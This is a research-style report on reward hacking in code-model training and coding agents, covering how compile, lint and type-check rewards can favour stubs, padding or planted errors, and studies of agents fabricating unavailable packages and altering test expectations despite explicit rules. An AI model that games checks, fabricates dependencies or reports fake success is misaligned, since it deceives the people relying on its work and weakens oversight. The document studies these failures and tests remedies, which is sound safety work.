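One correct program in a group cuts each stub's advantage by about three quarters, and three correct programs make it negative. But at a 5% pass rate, all six honest attempts fail about 74% of the time, so most groups would look more like the first row.

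Few real groups would contain only stubs and compile errors. With the failure rates above, six honest attempts might include two that fail a test, one that crashes and three that do not compile. If two stubs are added to the group, they and the two honest programs that fail a test all score −0.3, so each gets an advantage of +0.93. The update therefore raises the likelihood of an empty solution as much as that of a real but faulty one.

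Honest attempts fare worse once stubs are common. In a group of seven stubs and one honest attempt, the honest program gets +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it crashes or fails to compile. At the same rates, a crash or compile failure is twelve times as likely as a correct program. If all eight rollouts are stubs, the reward no longer pushes the model in any direction.

With a plain pass-or-fail reward for tests, a stub scores the same as any other failure. But many rollouts are wasted, because a group whose rollouts all get the same score produces no update. In one run with groups of four, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of the logged groups produced no update. A reward ladder that gives partial credit for compiling can produce updates from many such groups, but on a hard task those updates may only teach the model to prefer a stub to a program that does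 not compile.

An experiment outside coding supports this account of small rewards. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Agents earned 10 points for success and a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward. All three runs ended with near-perfect predictions but a success rate of 1% or less.

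Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents trained without the extra reward. Wang's explanation is the same cancellation: when every rollout in a group fails, the small reward accounts for most of the variation in reward, and normalisation scales it to the same size whatever its weight. The weight matters again if another term, such as a penalty for invalid actions, varies by a similar amount.

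GRPO can also favour stubs because they are short. In its standard form, it divides each rollout's update by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the rollout. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this gives short outputs with a positive advantage a larger update per token. If a 20-token stub and a 400-token program have the same positive advantage, each token of the stub gets twenty times the update. The difference shrinks if the model writes a long explanation before each. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

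### Counts, densities and differences

Rewards based on diagnostics have incentives of their own, and no test needs to fail for a stub to do well under them.

A penalty that counts diagnostics favours short code. Under the ESLint penalty that Yang and colleagues use, each error subtracts 0.1 and each warning 0.02. Suppose a model makes one error every 50 lines and causes one warning every 20. A 200-line component then loses 0.6 on average and a 20-line component loses 0.06, although the model makes mistakes at the same rate in both. Writing less code is a more dependable way to raise the score than writing better code. Yang and colleagues combine the penalty with other signals, and they found the compiler and linter alone insufficient in their experiments.

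Dividing by the number of statements, as in the Pylint score that Ouyang and colleagues train on, removes that advantage but gives one to padded code. Pylint's formula gives an error a weight of 5, so the nine-statement `average` function scores 4.4 if it has one error and no other findings. Adding 41 clean statements that do nothing useful raises the score to 9.0 without fixing the error. With enough padding, the score can get arbitrarily close to 10, but it can't reach 10 while the error remains.

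Under this formula, deleting a block of code still raises the score when the block has more weighted findings per statement than the file as a whole. For example, a file of 90 statements with two errors scores 8.9. If one of the errors is in a ten-statement function that nothing else uses, deleting the function raises the score to 9.4. Deleting ten clean statements instead would lower it to 8.75. The formula therefore encourages a model to keep or add easy code and delete the parts where it makes mistakes.

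A reward for removing diagnostics, such as Zhang's, gives 0.5 for either repairing `parse_price` or stubbing it. The stub earns this every time, but if an attempted repair clears the error only 60% of the time, it earns 0.3 on average, or less if failed attempts add new errors.

This reward also raises the possibility that a model plants errors in order to remove them. The plain formula does not pay for that. Over a whole rollout, the intermediate counts cancel:

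    w × (D_0 − D_1) + w × (D_1 − D_2) + … + w × (D_(T−1) − D_T) = w × (D_0 − D_T)

The model loses w when it plants an error and gains w when it removes one, so only the first and last error counts affect its total reward. If a developer changes the formula to stop penalizing increases in the count, the model gains w each time it plants and removes an error, and it can repeat this until it runs out of steps.

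Zhang's rule sets the diagnostics term to zero when the checked scope changes, which could allow a similar exploit. If creating a file counts as such a change, a model could create one with ten errors without penalty and then correct them for 10 × 0.5 = 5 points, more than twice the total reward in Zhang's sample record. A model could also gain by introducing errors before the scoring program first counts them.

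Rewards for individual steps may cause problems even when their total is safe. Wang's prediction reward had the same cancelling form, so it could change a rollout's total reward by at most its weight. The agents still collapsed because the algorithm normalised individual step rewards and never used their sum.

### Why hard modules are the first to go

The break-even formula suggests that a model will drop the harder modules. A stub takes about the same effort to write for any module, while the reward for an honest attempt falls as the module gets harder.

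The chance that an honest attempt is correct can fall quickly as the number of conditionals grows. *StepCoder*, by Dou and colleagues, models the chance of a correct program as a product, with one factor for each conditional statement and one for the remaining code. Suppose the model gets each conditional right 90% of the time and everything else right every time. A program with five conditionals is then correct 59% of the time, one with ten 35% of the time, and one with twenty 12% of the time. The chance drops below the 22% threshold between fourteen and fifteen conditionals. Real mistakes are not independent, so the exact crossing point means little, but an honest attempt is most likely to earn less than a stub when the code is long and has many branches.

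In a project with several modules, one that does not compile can also waste the work done on the others. Suppose a program has two modules, each with half of the tests:

- The easy module compiles 95% of the time and passes its tests 80% of the time.
- The hard module compiles 50% of the time and passes its tests 5% of the time.

If either module fails to compile, the whole program gets −1. Otherwise it gets the partial-credit reward from *RLTF*. Assuming that the modules succeed or fail independently, that a module passes all of its tests or none, and that a stub always compiles but passes nothing, the average rewards are:

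| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Attempts both modules | −0.38 |
| Stubs only the hard module | +0.19 |
| Stubs only the easy module | −0.62 |
| Stubs both modules | −0.30 |

Stubbing the hard module is the best choice by a wide margin. Attempting it adds a small chance of extra credit but halves the chance that the program compiles, and with it the chance of getting credit for the easy module. The stubbed program builds and passes half of its tests, but it lacks the module that most needed work.

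Diagnostic counts point the same way if difficult code contains more errors for a stub to clear. GRPO also gives hard tasks extra weight. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, the weight on a small improvement in the pass rate p is:

    1 / √(p × (1 − p))

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a weight of 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5%. The larger weight helps when the group contains a correct program to learn from, but when rollouts differ only in that some are stubs, it strengthens the push towards stubbing.

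### What the arithmetic leaves out

A reward can only reinforce a stub that the model has written. If the starting model stubs a function in one attempt out of 1,000, a group of eight attempts contains a stub about 0.8% of the time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used 64 attempts per question, and a group of that size would contain one about 6% of the time. Over thousands of groups, either rate produces many stubs that training can reinforce, and a rare stub gets an especially large advantage if everything else in its group fails to compile. A model that never writes stubs for a given kind of task would not learn to do so from this reward, however high they would score. But it seems unlikely that a model would never write stubs when coding, since programmers write them for legitimate reasons and models learn from their code.

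The calculation also assumes a fixed honest pass rate. Training can raise that rate, and a model that passes the threshold early may never be rewarded more for a stub than for an honest attempt. This depends on how quickly the model learns the task and how soon it first writes a stub.

Many training set-ups also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point. Shojaee and colleagues subtract such a penalty from the reward, and the sandbox experiments by Dou and colleagues use this form:

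    reward − β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

They set β to 0.02. If the starting model stubs one attempt in 1,000 and training makes it stub every time, the average penalty is 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14. That is about half of the stub's 0.275 lead in the first example, so the stub still earns more than an honest attempt. If the starting model stubs one attempt in a million, the penalty is about 0.28 and cancels the lead. The penalty is therefore a good defence against strange outputs but a weaker one against shortcuts the model already uses occasionally.

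*DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04, but GRPO applies the penalty separately from the normalised advantages, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that it is unnecessary when a fixed rule scores the answers, because a rule, unlike a learned reward model, does not become less accurate as the model changes. That is reasonable for a rule that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. A compiler is just as consistent, but it accepts stubs throughout training.

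Other parts of a reward can also change whether a stub earns more than an honest attempt. PPOCoder adds points for matching the structure of a reference solution, including the share of its syntax tree that the program reproduces, which is small for a stub. In the first example, an honest attempt would overtake the stub if these terms gave it an average lead of more than 0.275. CodeRL and RLTF instead keep training on reference solutions alongside the reward, which pushes the model towards complete programs.

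## What happened when models were trained on compile and lint rewards?

Results from published training runs are mixed. Some models that earned reward only from a static check learned to write empty, trivial or broken programs. Others kept most of their ability to solve problems, and one model trained on Pylint scores alone did better than the same model trained on tests.

### The blank program

Wang and colleagues, who described the blank-string exploit, built a system called CompCoder in 2022. They started with CodeGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on source code. They cut the last 25 tokens from short Python functions and rewarded the model if its replacement ending made the whole function compile. They warn that reinforcement learning readily exploits such a reward and produces code that compiles but differs greatly from what the original model would write. They give no figures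 for a run without safeguards.

Their safeguards were a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a minimum output length, and a rule that counted whitespace-only output as a failure. With these in place, the compile rate rose from 46.84% for CodeGPT to 94.48%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 76.48%. The rest of the gain came from training the model alongside a classifier that predicts whether code compiles, and from using the classifier to choose among five candidate endings.

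Wang and colleagues also measured edit similarity, which is higher when fewer single-character edits would turn the model's code into the programmer's. It barely changed, from 64.47 to 64.53. This is decent evidence that the model did not fill the gap with unrelated text, which would probably have lowered the score. It doesn't show that the new endings work, because a single-character edit, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign, can make every result wrong. Wang and colleagues' compile check covered only Python's grammar. They ran no tests and name unit tests as future work.

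The flat score also means the new endings were, on average, no closer to the real code than the old ones. Adding a missing bracket is a tiny edit, so the result is consistent with a model that mostly learned to avoid small syntax errors.

The pattern was similar when the model wrote whole functions from descriptions. The compile rate rose from 70.3% to 96.2%, and edit similarity rose from 61.82 to 62.74. The minimum length in that task was 96 tokens, which ruled out the shortest stubs.

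### Programs that pass and do nothing

*FormaRL* (2025) describes training models to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, a language for statements and proofs that a computer can check. When the reward came only from the syntax check, the model quickly learned to write the same simple statement for every problem. Adding a second check, in which a language model judges whether the statement matches the problem, fixed this. Training also failed without the syntax check, because the model copied the problem's wording into its answer, which preserved the meaning but was not a formal statement.

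Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, report a similar failure on a software security dataset. In early experiments, they rewarded the model only for code in which their analysis tool found no flaws. The model learned to write empty code or comments.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write small React apps on request. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and ESLint. The compile rate on requests held back from training rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write apps that showed a blank page. Visual quality, which another model judged from screenshots, stopped improving. To count as compiling, an app also had to render in a browser without an error, which a blank page does.

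Yang and colleagues show one of these rollouts, for a crop-rotation planner. It starts sensibly, with a heading and two labelled number fields, but then a button's attributes turn into a run of unrelated words, and two text strings never close. An unclosed string is normally a syntax error, so the compile step may have been lenient. The output looks more like the work of a model that can no longer write React beyond the first few lines than like a tidy stub.

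Adding a judge to the reward removed the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each app's source code and scored it from 0 to 10 on whether the code was valid, did the task and would look good. Page quality then improved along with the compile rate. With the full reward, which included this judge, the same 3B model's apps compiled more than 90% of the time, a higher rate than with the compiler and linter alone. Most configurations in the study used a single random seed, so a repeat run might collapse at a different point or not at all.

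### Repairing builds in large repositories

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to repair C and C++ repositories that failed to compile. The agent had up to 50 steps to search, edit and rebuild each repository. The median repository had 1,339 source files, but the median correct repair changed only three lines. The tasks came without tests, so Li and colleagues used another language model, Kimi-K2.5, to compare each compiling patch against the developer's own repair.

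One version of the agent received a reward of 1 if its code compiled and 0 otherwise. Its compile rate rose sharply at first and then fell back. The share of patches that both compiled and did the same thing as the developer's repair stayed flat or dipped slightly. Li and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which training favours shortcuts such as stubs and commented-out lines.

That may be right, but they publish no count of such edits, and the falling compile rate fits poorly with their interpretation. A model that had learned to get past the compiler should have kept producing code that compiled. The agent also became worse at simple text replacements, which suggests that training was damaging its basic skills as well.

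Another version earned 0.5 for compiling and 0.5 more if the judge found the patch equivalent to the developer's. The share of patches that met both conditions rose from 38.5% before training to 53.5% after a second stage of training that gave more weight to useful steps. Near the end of training, about 90% of patches compiled and 53% met both conditions, so more than a third still compiled without satisfying the judge.

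### The same mypy reward at different model sizes

Yao and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, varying the reward and the model size on the same task. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 2,000 Python problems. One reward was 1 if a checker built on mypy found no issues and 0 otherwise. Another was the share of tests passed, and a third combined the two. Their example of the checker's output includes an error for a missing return type, so deleting annotations would not have worked as a shortcut.

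The table gives the share of test problems on which the smallest and largest models succeeded.

| Model | Reward | Passed tests | No mypy issues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B | tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B | mypy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | tests and mypy | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
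| 7B | tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | mypy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B | tests and mypy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

After the smallest model was trained on mypy alone, almost all of its programs passed the type checker, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. This means about 95% of its programs passed mypy but failed the tests. Yao and colleagues don't describe what these programs contained, so they could be stubs or incorrect attempts with good type annotations.

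Training on mypy alone affected the largest model very differently. Its test score fell by only 2.5 points, and its share of programs that were both correct and clean rose fivefold. The 3B model's test score fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, while its share of correct and clean programs rose from 9.8% to 44.3%. Yao and colleagues emphasise that the combined reward beat either single reward, which is true at every size on this task, but mypy alone did little damage to the two larger models' test scores.

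Training without the static check made the 7B model's code less secure on a set of database tasks. Yao and colleagues tested its programs with a detector for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through a text field. Before training, 88.2% of the programs passed. After training on functional tests alone, only 5.9% did.

### When Pylint beat tests

Ouyang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using a static check as the sole reward. They trained two diffusion models for code, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, on a hard subset of Python problems and compared five rewards. The "any code" reward below is given when a program can extract some code from the output, and the similarity reward compares the answer with a reference solution. HumanEval and MBPP consist mostly of short functions, while LiveCodeBench has harder, competition-style problems. A problem counted as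 solved only if three separate attempts all passed its tests.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | any code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| DiffuCoder | code that parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| DiffuCoder | Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Dream-Coder | tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
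| Dream-Coder | any code | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Dream-Coder | code that parses | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Dream-Coder | Pylint score | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Dream-Coder | similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

DiffuCoder scored higher on all three benchmarks when trained with a Pylint reward than with a test-based reward. The lead was 13.2 points on HumanEval but under one point on the other two. All runs used the same random seed, so the two smaller differences could easily be noise. Rewarding code merely for parsing led to a LiveCodeBench score about half as high as with either of the other rewards.

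The Pylint-trained model's 13.2-point lead over the test-trained model on HumanEval is also weaker evidence for the Pylint reward than it looks. DiffuCoder scored 65.2 when rewarded for producing any code at all, which is already 11.3 points above the test-trained model. Almost every rollout soon earned that reward, which left little to learn from, so this model probably stayed close to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues list no score for the untrained model, but if this run is a fair substitute, training on Pylint added about two points and training on tests removed about eleven. The experiment would then be mainly evidence that the test reward went wrong.

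Dream-Coder gives weaker support. The model scored higher when trained on a Pylint reward than on a test reward by 1.8 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench, but 0.1 lower on MBPP. Its LiveCodeBench score with the Pylint reward was 4.0, about half of what it scored when rewarded for producing any code at all.

Adding static checks to the test reward did not reliably help either. When Ouyang and colleagues combined tests with rewards for extractable code, parsing and the Pylint score, DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score fell from 14.9 to 10.8. Dream-Coder's score rose from 3.6 to 3.9, and reached 11.1 only when the mixture also included similarity to the reference solution. During training, the rewards for extractable and parsable code rose quickly and made up much of the total, while the test reward stayed low. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the easy rewards came to dominate training.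 This is hard to reconcile with Pylint's success when used alone, unless the other rewards or chance variation between runs caused the problem.

### Why the results may differ

No experiment varied all the relevant conditions, so any explanation is partly interpretation. The most convincing factor is how easily the model can write real code that passes the check. A 7B model that already solves most of its problems can satisfy mypy by adding annotations to its usual answers. The 0.5B model solves about a fifth of them, and may produce an annotated program that does nothing more easily than a correct solution that passes mypy.

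The React run fits this account too. Under ordinary GRPO with the full reward, the 3B model's compile rate stayed near zero until about step 75, so getting complete apps to compile must have been hard for it. A skeleton with a heading and two input fields was a much easier target. The build-repair results fit less well, because that model was larger and more capable but still did not benefit from a compile reward.

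The small size of the tasks may have kept the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained from gaming the reward. Their programs were limited to 256 tokens. When a full solution takes only twenty lines, replacing it with a stub avoids few Pylint findings. In a React app or a large repository, an honest attempt can fail in many more places.

DiffuCoder's near-zero test reward probably explains much of Pylint's advantage. Ouyang and colleagues then made the problems easier during training by revealing some tokens from the reference solutions. With a quarter of the tokens revealed at random, the model trained on tests scored 68.1 on HumanEval and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the Pylint run without hints. Test rewards seem to have worked about as well as Pylint rewards once the model could pass the tests more often. The evidence is shaky, though, because revealing half of the tokens at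 random brought the HumanEval score back down to 54.5.

Their results by difficulty agree with this. Pylint was the best single reward on the hard training problems, where few attempts pass. On medium problems, a reward that included tests gave the best LiveCodeBench score. On easy problems, similarity to the reference solution gave the best HumanEval score of any single reward.

A richer check may also leave less room for trivial answers. Under Pylint's default rules, a file that contains only `print(0)` scores 0, because it has one statement and no description at the top. The ESLint penalty has no such effect. But adding a one-line description would raise the Pylint score to 10, so the rule offers little protection. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder scored much higher with the Pylint reward than with a parsing reward (15.5 against 7.3), while Dream-Coder scored lower (4.0 against 7.7).

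Training length could matter as well. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass over their data with a third of the learning rate that Li and colleagues used, which gave their models less opportunity to find and repeat a shortcut. In the build-repair experiment, the compile rate looked good early on and deteriorated later, so anyone who stopped the run at its peak and looked only at the compile rate would have considered it a success.

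Benchmark averages may also hide some gaming. A model could learn to write lint-clean filler for problems it cannot solve while still answering the easier ones properly, and its score would stay the same. Even in DiffuCoder's Pylint run, about 85% of LiveCodeBench problems remained unsolved, and Ouyang and colleagues do not describe the failed programs.

### No record of learned suppression comments

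The researchers did not report any model learning to add suppression comments such as `# type: ignore` in these training runs. The shortcuts they documented are blank or trivial programs, irrelevant statements and pages that show nothing. Mypy, Pylint and ESLint all obey suppression comments unless configured to ignore them, so several of the models could probably have used them. But none of the researchers reports having counted such comments, so their absence from the published results is weak evidence that models do not learn to write them.

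The closest evidence comes from a human audit of the build-repair agent. Li and colleagues took 400 patches that compiled, 200 of which the judging model had accepted. Human reviewers disagreed with 24 of those acceptances. Eleven patches suppressed the diagnostic without fixing its cause, and another 6 were cruder workarounds, such as disabling a warning. Together these 17 make up 8.5% of the accepted patches.

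The audit can't show that training caused this. The patches came from four trained versions of the agent, only one of which learned from compile success alone, and Li and colleagues do not break these categories down by version or compare them with the untrained model. They also categorised only the patches on which the judge and the reviewers disagreed, so the count omits any suppression that both rejected. The audit does show that a judge can accept such patches even when it reads the code and has the correct repair for comparison.

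The type of task may help explain why nobody has reported a model learning to add suppression comments. People seldom put these comments in answers to short programming puzzles, so a model trained on such puzzles may write them too rarely for training to reinforce. They are much more common in large, long-lived codebases. A model also doesn't need them if it can get full marks with an empty file.

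In other recent systems, static checks determine only part of the reward, so it is harder to tell what training on them did. *QiMeng-CRUX* (2025) describes a model that writes Verilog, a language for designing circuits. Its compile reward starts with a weight of 3 out of 14, which drops to 1.5 after the first tenth of a pass through the data. *SecureCodeRL* uses findings from Bandit, a security linter, to lower the reward of programs that pass their tests. A suppression comment could still increase the reward in either system.

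Two further projects based the reward on a learned model's predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024) trains a reward model to predict the score that a static analyser would give. *PIPer* (2025) uses a language model to predict whether a script that sets up a repository's environment will finish successfully and how many issues pyright will report. In both designs, a suppression would raise the reward only if the model predicted that it would improve the result.

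## How often do working agents delete or suppress code, and when is that justified?

The training experiments compared models under known rewards. Studies of working agents can rarely do that, because companies seldom publish the rewards they use. An agent that writes `any` or `# type: ignore` may have learned to do so from a compile reward or from human code, or it may be following a user's instructions or responding to its prompts and tools. Most field studies therefore count shortcuts without showing what caused them.

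### Escape types in TypeScript pull requests

The closest comparison between agents and people comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, started with 33,596 TypeScript pull requests from five coding agents and 5,080 from people. A search for type-related words and syntax cut these to 1,083 from agents and 655 from people. GPT-4o then classified these and checked its own classifications, which left 545 from agents and 269 from people that changed how the code used types.

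Lee and colleagues found that agents added an average of 2.16 uses of `any` per request, nine times the 0.24 that people added. These figures compare average counts, not the share of requests that add an `any`, so they don't show that agents are nine times "more likely" to introduce one, as the paper says.

The difference is also less uniform than it looks from the ratio. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the data, is only 0.32. That implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. Much of the gap probably comes from a minority of requests that each added many `any`s.

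Some of the agents' extra `any`s may also come from larger requests, since the study counted them per request and not per line of code. Agents used more of every type feature in the study, including safe ones. Their requests contained an average of 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.66 for people. This is consistent with agents making larger requests or doing different work.

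Two of the listed features override the type checker. A type assertion makes the compiler treat a value as a given type, and a non-null assertion makes it treat a value as present. Agents used both more often than people did.

Cursor added 2.46 `any` types for each one it removed and OpenAI Codex added 2.34, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. Users may have given each product different tasks, so these differences may not come from the models.

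Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. That may be true, but they don't report how many of the added `any`s silenced an error, and they didn't study what users had asked for. Agents' pull requests did contain more escape types, which is a reason to review them carefully, but the counts don't show that the agents were trying to get past the compiler.

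No comparable count exists for deleted code in these requests, although FreshBrew, a benchmark for upgrading Java projects, has caught agents removing whole modules.

### Why acceptance rates are a poor guide

In the TypeScript study, maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and 25.3% of people's, but they also rejected far more of the agents' requests.

| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
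| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of decided requests | 52% | 91% |

The requests in the third row were presumably still open when the researchers collected the data. Leaving them out reverses the result, giving people a much higher acceptance rate.

A different sample supports the reversed version. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examines 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of these, compared with 91.0% of human pull requests. Most rejections were for project-related reasons, such as someone having already solved the problem another way or the pull request being too large. The 1.8 ratio is therefore weak evidence that reviewers let bad types through.

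Acceptance also depends on who reviews the changes. Mao, Kapus and colleagues (2025), in *WhatsCode*, describe a system at WhatsApp that uses a language model to repair lint findings. The system checks each repair with the linter, the compiler and a limited set of tests, lets the model retry up to five times, and then sends the change to a person. When a dedicated team reviewed one type of finding, 83% of the unedited AI changes reached the main codebase, compared with 31% for another type reviewed by code owners across the company, who often ignored the changes. The two types also differed in difficulty, but Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of reviewers. They also saw reviewers approve AI changes they assumed did nothing, even when this contradicted the summary.

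### Packages that no agent could install

Matter built four repositories, each with tests that need a package the agent cannot obtain. This removes every honest way to succeed, so that a shortcut is unmistakable. One package was on a private server that required credentials, another was available only inside a company's network, and a third came only through the vendor's own channel. The fourth was on a server whose security certificate the agent's machine did not trust.

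The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement package or changed the tests, so Matter counted every passing run as a fabrication. This count would miss any agent that wrote a replacement but failed to get it working, so the figures may understate how often agents tried.

Most of the runs used the model Qwen3.5 Plus in SetupX, the repository-installing agent described earlier. Without a rule against replacements, all 16 runs in the first comparison fabricated the package. Matter then added a rule to the prompt, which SetupX resends to the model at every step. The rule prohibited the agent from writing, stubbing or copying in a missing dependency and required it to report that setup was impossible. Despite the rule, 15 of 24 runs fabricated the package, though the drop is unlikely to be chance.

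Putting the same rule in the repository's documentation had less effect. The package was fabricated in 21 of 24 runs, compared with 24 of 24 when the file contained neutral text. Many agents never opened the file. Matter then showed it to them at the first step, and 9 of 12 runs still fabricated the package. In a matching set of 12 runs with the rule in the prompt instead, all 12 fabricated it. That result is hard to reconcile with the 15 of 24 above and shows how much results from such small samples can vary.

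SetupX requires the model to write down its thinking before each command, and in the logs, agents mention the rule before breaking it. In one run, the agent recalled that it could not stub the package, tried the package server again, and then decided to create the package anyway, writing that this was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In another, the agent quoted part of the rule, acknowledged that it should report a failure, and then described its replacement as the missing dependency that the project needed. Matter cautions that what an agent writes before acting is not necessarily why it acts.

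Matter removed components from three real projects. Their correct contents were available from public sources, and SetupX restored all three projects properly instead of fabricating replacements. In a fourth project, Matter added a test that needed a secret key. SetupX looked for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a replacement package that returned the invented key and changed the test's expected value to match.

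It is debatable whether the runs without a rule count as cheating, since programmers often use stand-ins for unavailable services in tests and these agents had no instruction against it. The larger problem is that SetupX and Repo2Run mostly recorded the result as a successful setup, so anyone relying on that record would believe the real package was there.

### Which measures stopped the fabrication

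Matter built a simpler agent to test remedies one at a time. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for finishing with an explanation. Matter ran it on two repositories that were impossible to set up honestly and on a control repository that could be. Changing the goal from making the tests pass to reporting whether they passed had no effect, and all 24 runs on the impossible repositories ended in fabrication under each wording.

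The table gives the number of fabricated runs out of 16 for each of the other measures. The "complaint box" is a tool for reporting a problem with the task. The policy is a file in the repository that prohibits reward hacking, and the prompt is an instruction to the agent not to complete the task if doing so would break the policy. Matter took the policy and the prompt from a 2026 study by Francesca Gomez, in which together they cut reward hacking across eight models from 23.6% to 5.3%.

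| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Complaint box | 16 | 16 |
| Policy | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and complaint box | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and complaint box | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule, complaint box and a stop after reporting | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the complaint box when it was the only measure. The original policy mentioned "mock or fake data" but not packages. Explicitly banning replacement packages made a large difference when the box was also available. For Luna, a direct rule was enough by itself, and all 16 runs ended with a report of failure.

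The direct rule alone was not enough for Qwen either. It fabricated in three of 16 runs and kept working until it reached the 60-step limit in the other 13. With the box and the stop added, 15 runs ended in a report and one reached the limit. The fall from three fabrications to none could easily be chance, but the change in how the runs ended is much clearer.

Part of that last result comes from the software ending the run rather than from the model's behavior. Matter added this stop because some agents reported the problem and then kept working, which gave them another chance to write a replacement. No condition used the direct rule and the box without the stop, so the stop's separate effect is unknown.

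The true rate could also be fairly high despite the result of zero out of 16. An agent that fabricated packages 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of fabricating none in 16 independent runs. The measures did not make the agents give up too easily. The agents set up the control repository in all eight runs of every condition and never filed a complaint about it.

The same combination was less reliable in the other two systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, where Matter tested it with Qwen. Without it, each system fabricated the package in 15 of 16 runs. With the instructions added and the complaint box offered as one more text command, Repo2Run fabricated it in all 16 runs and SetupX in 7. Matter then gave the agents their actions as structured tool calls, as in the simpler agent. SetupX fell to zero, but Repo2Run still fabricated the package in 13 of 16 runs. Repo2Run's prompt strongly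 emphasised passing the tests, and the system reminded the agent of this after every step. Replacing the prompt and removing the reminder brought Repo2Run to zero too. Matter made both changes together, so either could have been responsible.

These agents were trying to pass tests, not to satisfy a compiler or linter, and Matter did not train them. A fake package can satisfy an import check as well as a test, so agents under pressure to produce a clean build might behave similarly. The experiments don't establish that they would, and can't be used to estimate how often.

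### General cheating rates in current models

The near-total rate of fabrication on impossible tasks should not be taken as the normal rate. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. It pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results.

The rates vary widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

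None of these figures measures static checks separately. A model could refuse to tamper with tests and still use `any` freely, perhaps because programmers treat using `any` as ordinary practice. The scenarios also differ from Matter's in whether the task can be done honestly. Every pass on an impossible task is a cheat, while an agent that can do the work honestly has less reason to look for a shortcut.

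Gray Swan argues that even low rates of cheating matter because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be about 98%. These figures illustrate the argument but do not predict what a user would see, because ordinary work may offer fewer or weaker temptations than a benchmark designed to find cheating.

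### How people use suppressions

Suppression is also normal in human code, so an agent's suppressions need to be compared with those people write. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, found 7,357 Pylint suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200, more than 40% of the total. An agent's suppressions are therefore easier to judge against the project it is working on than against a general average. Even that comparison may miss some suppressions, because 26 of the projects also filtered warnings through configuration files, which Hu and colleagues did not count.

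Most of the comments concerned problems less serious than a probable bug. Breaches of convention accounted for 35.5% and overly broad exception handlers for another 18.4%. Only 10.4% were in the category for bugs and runtime errors.

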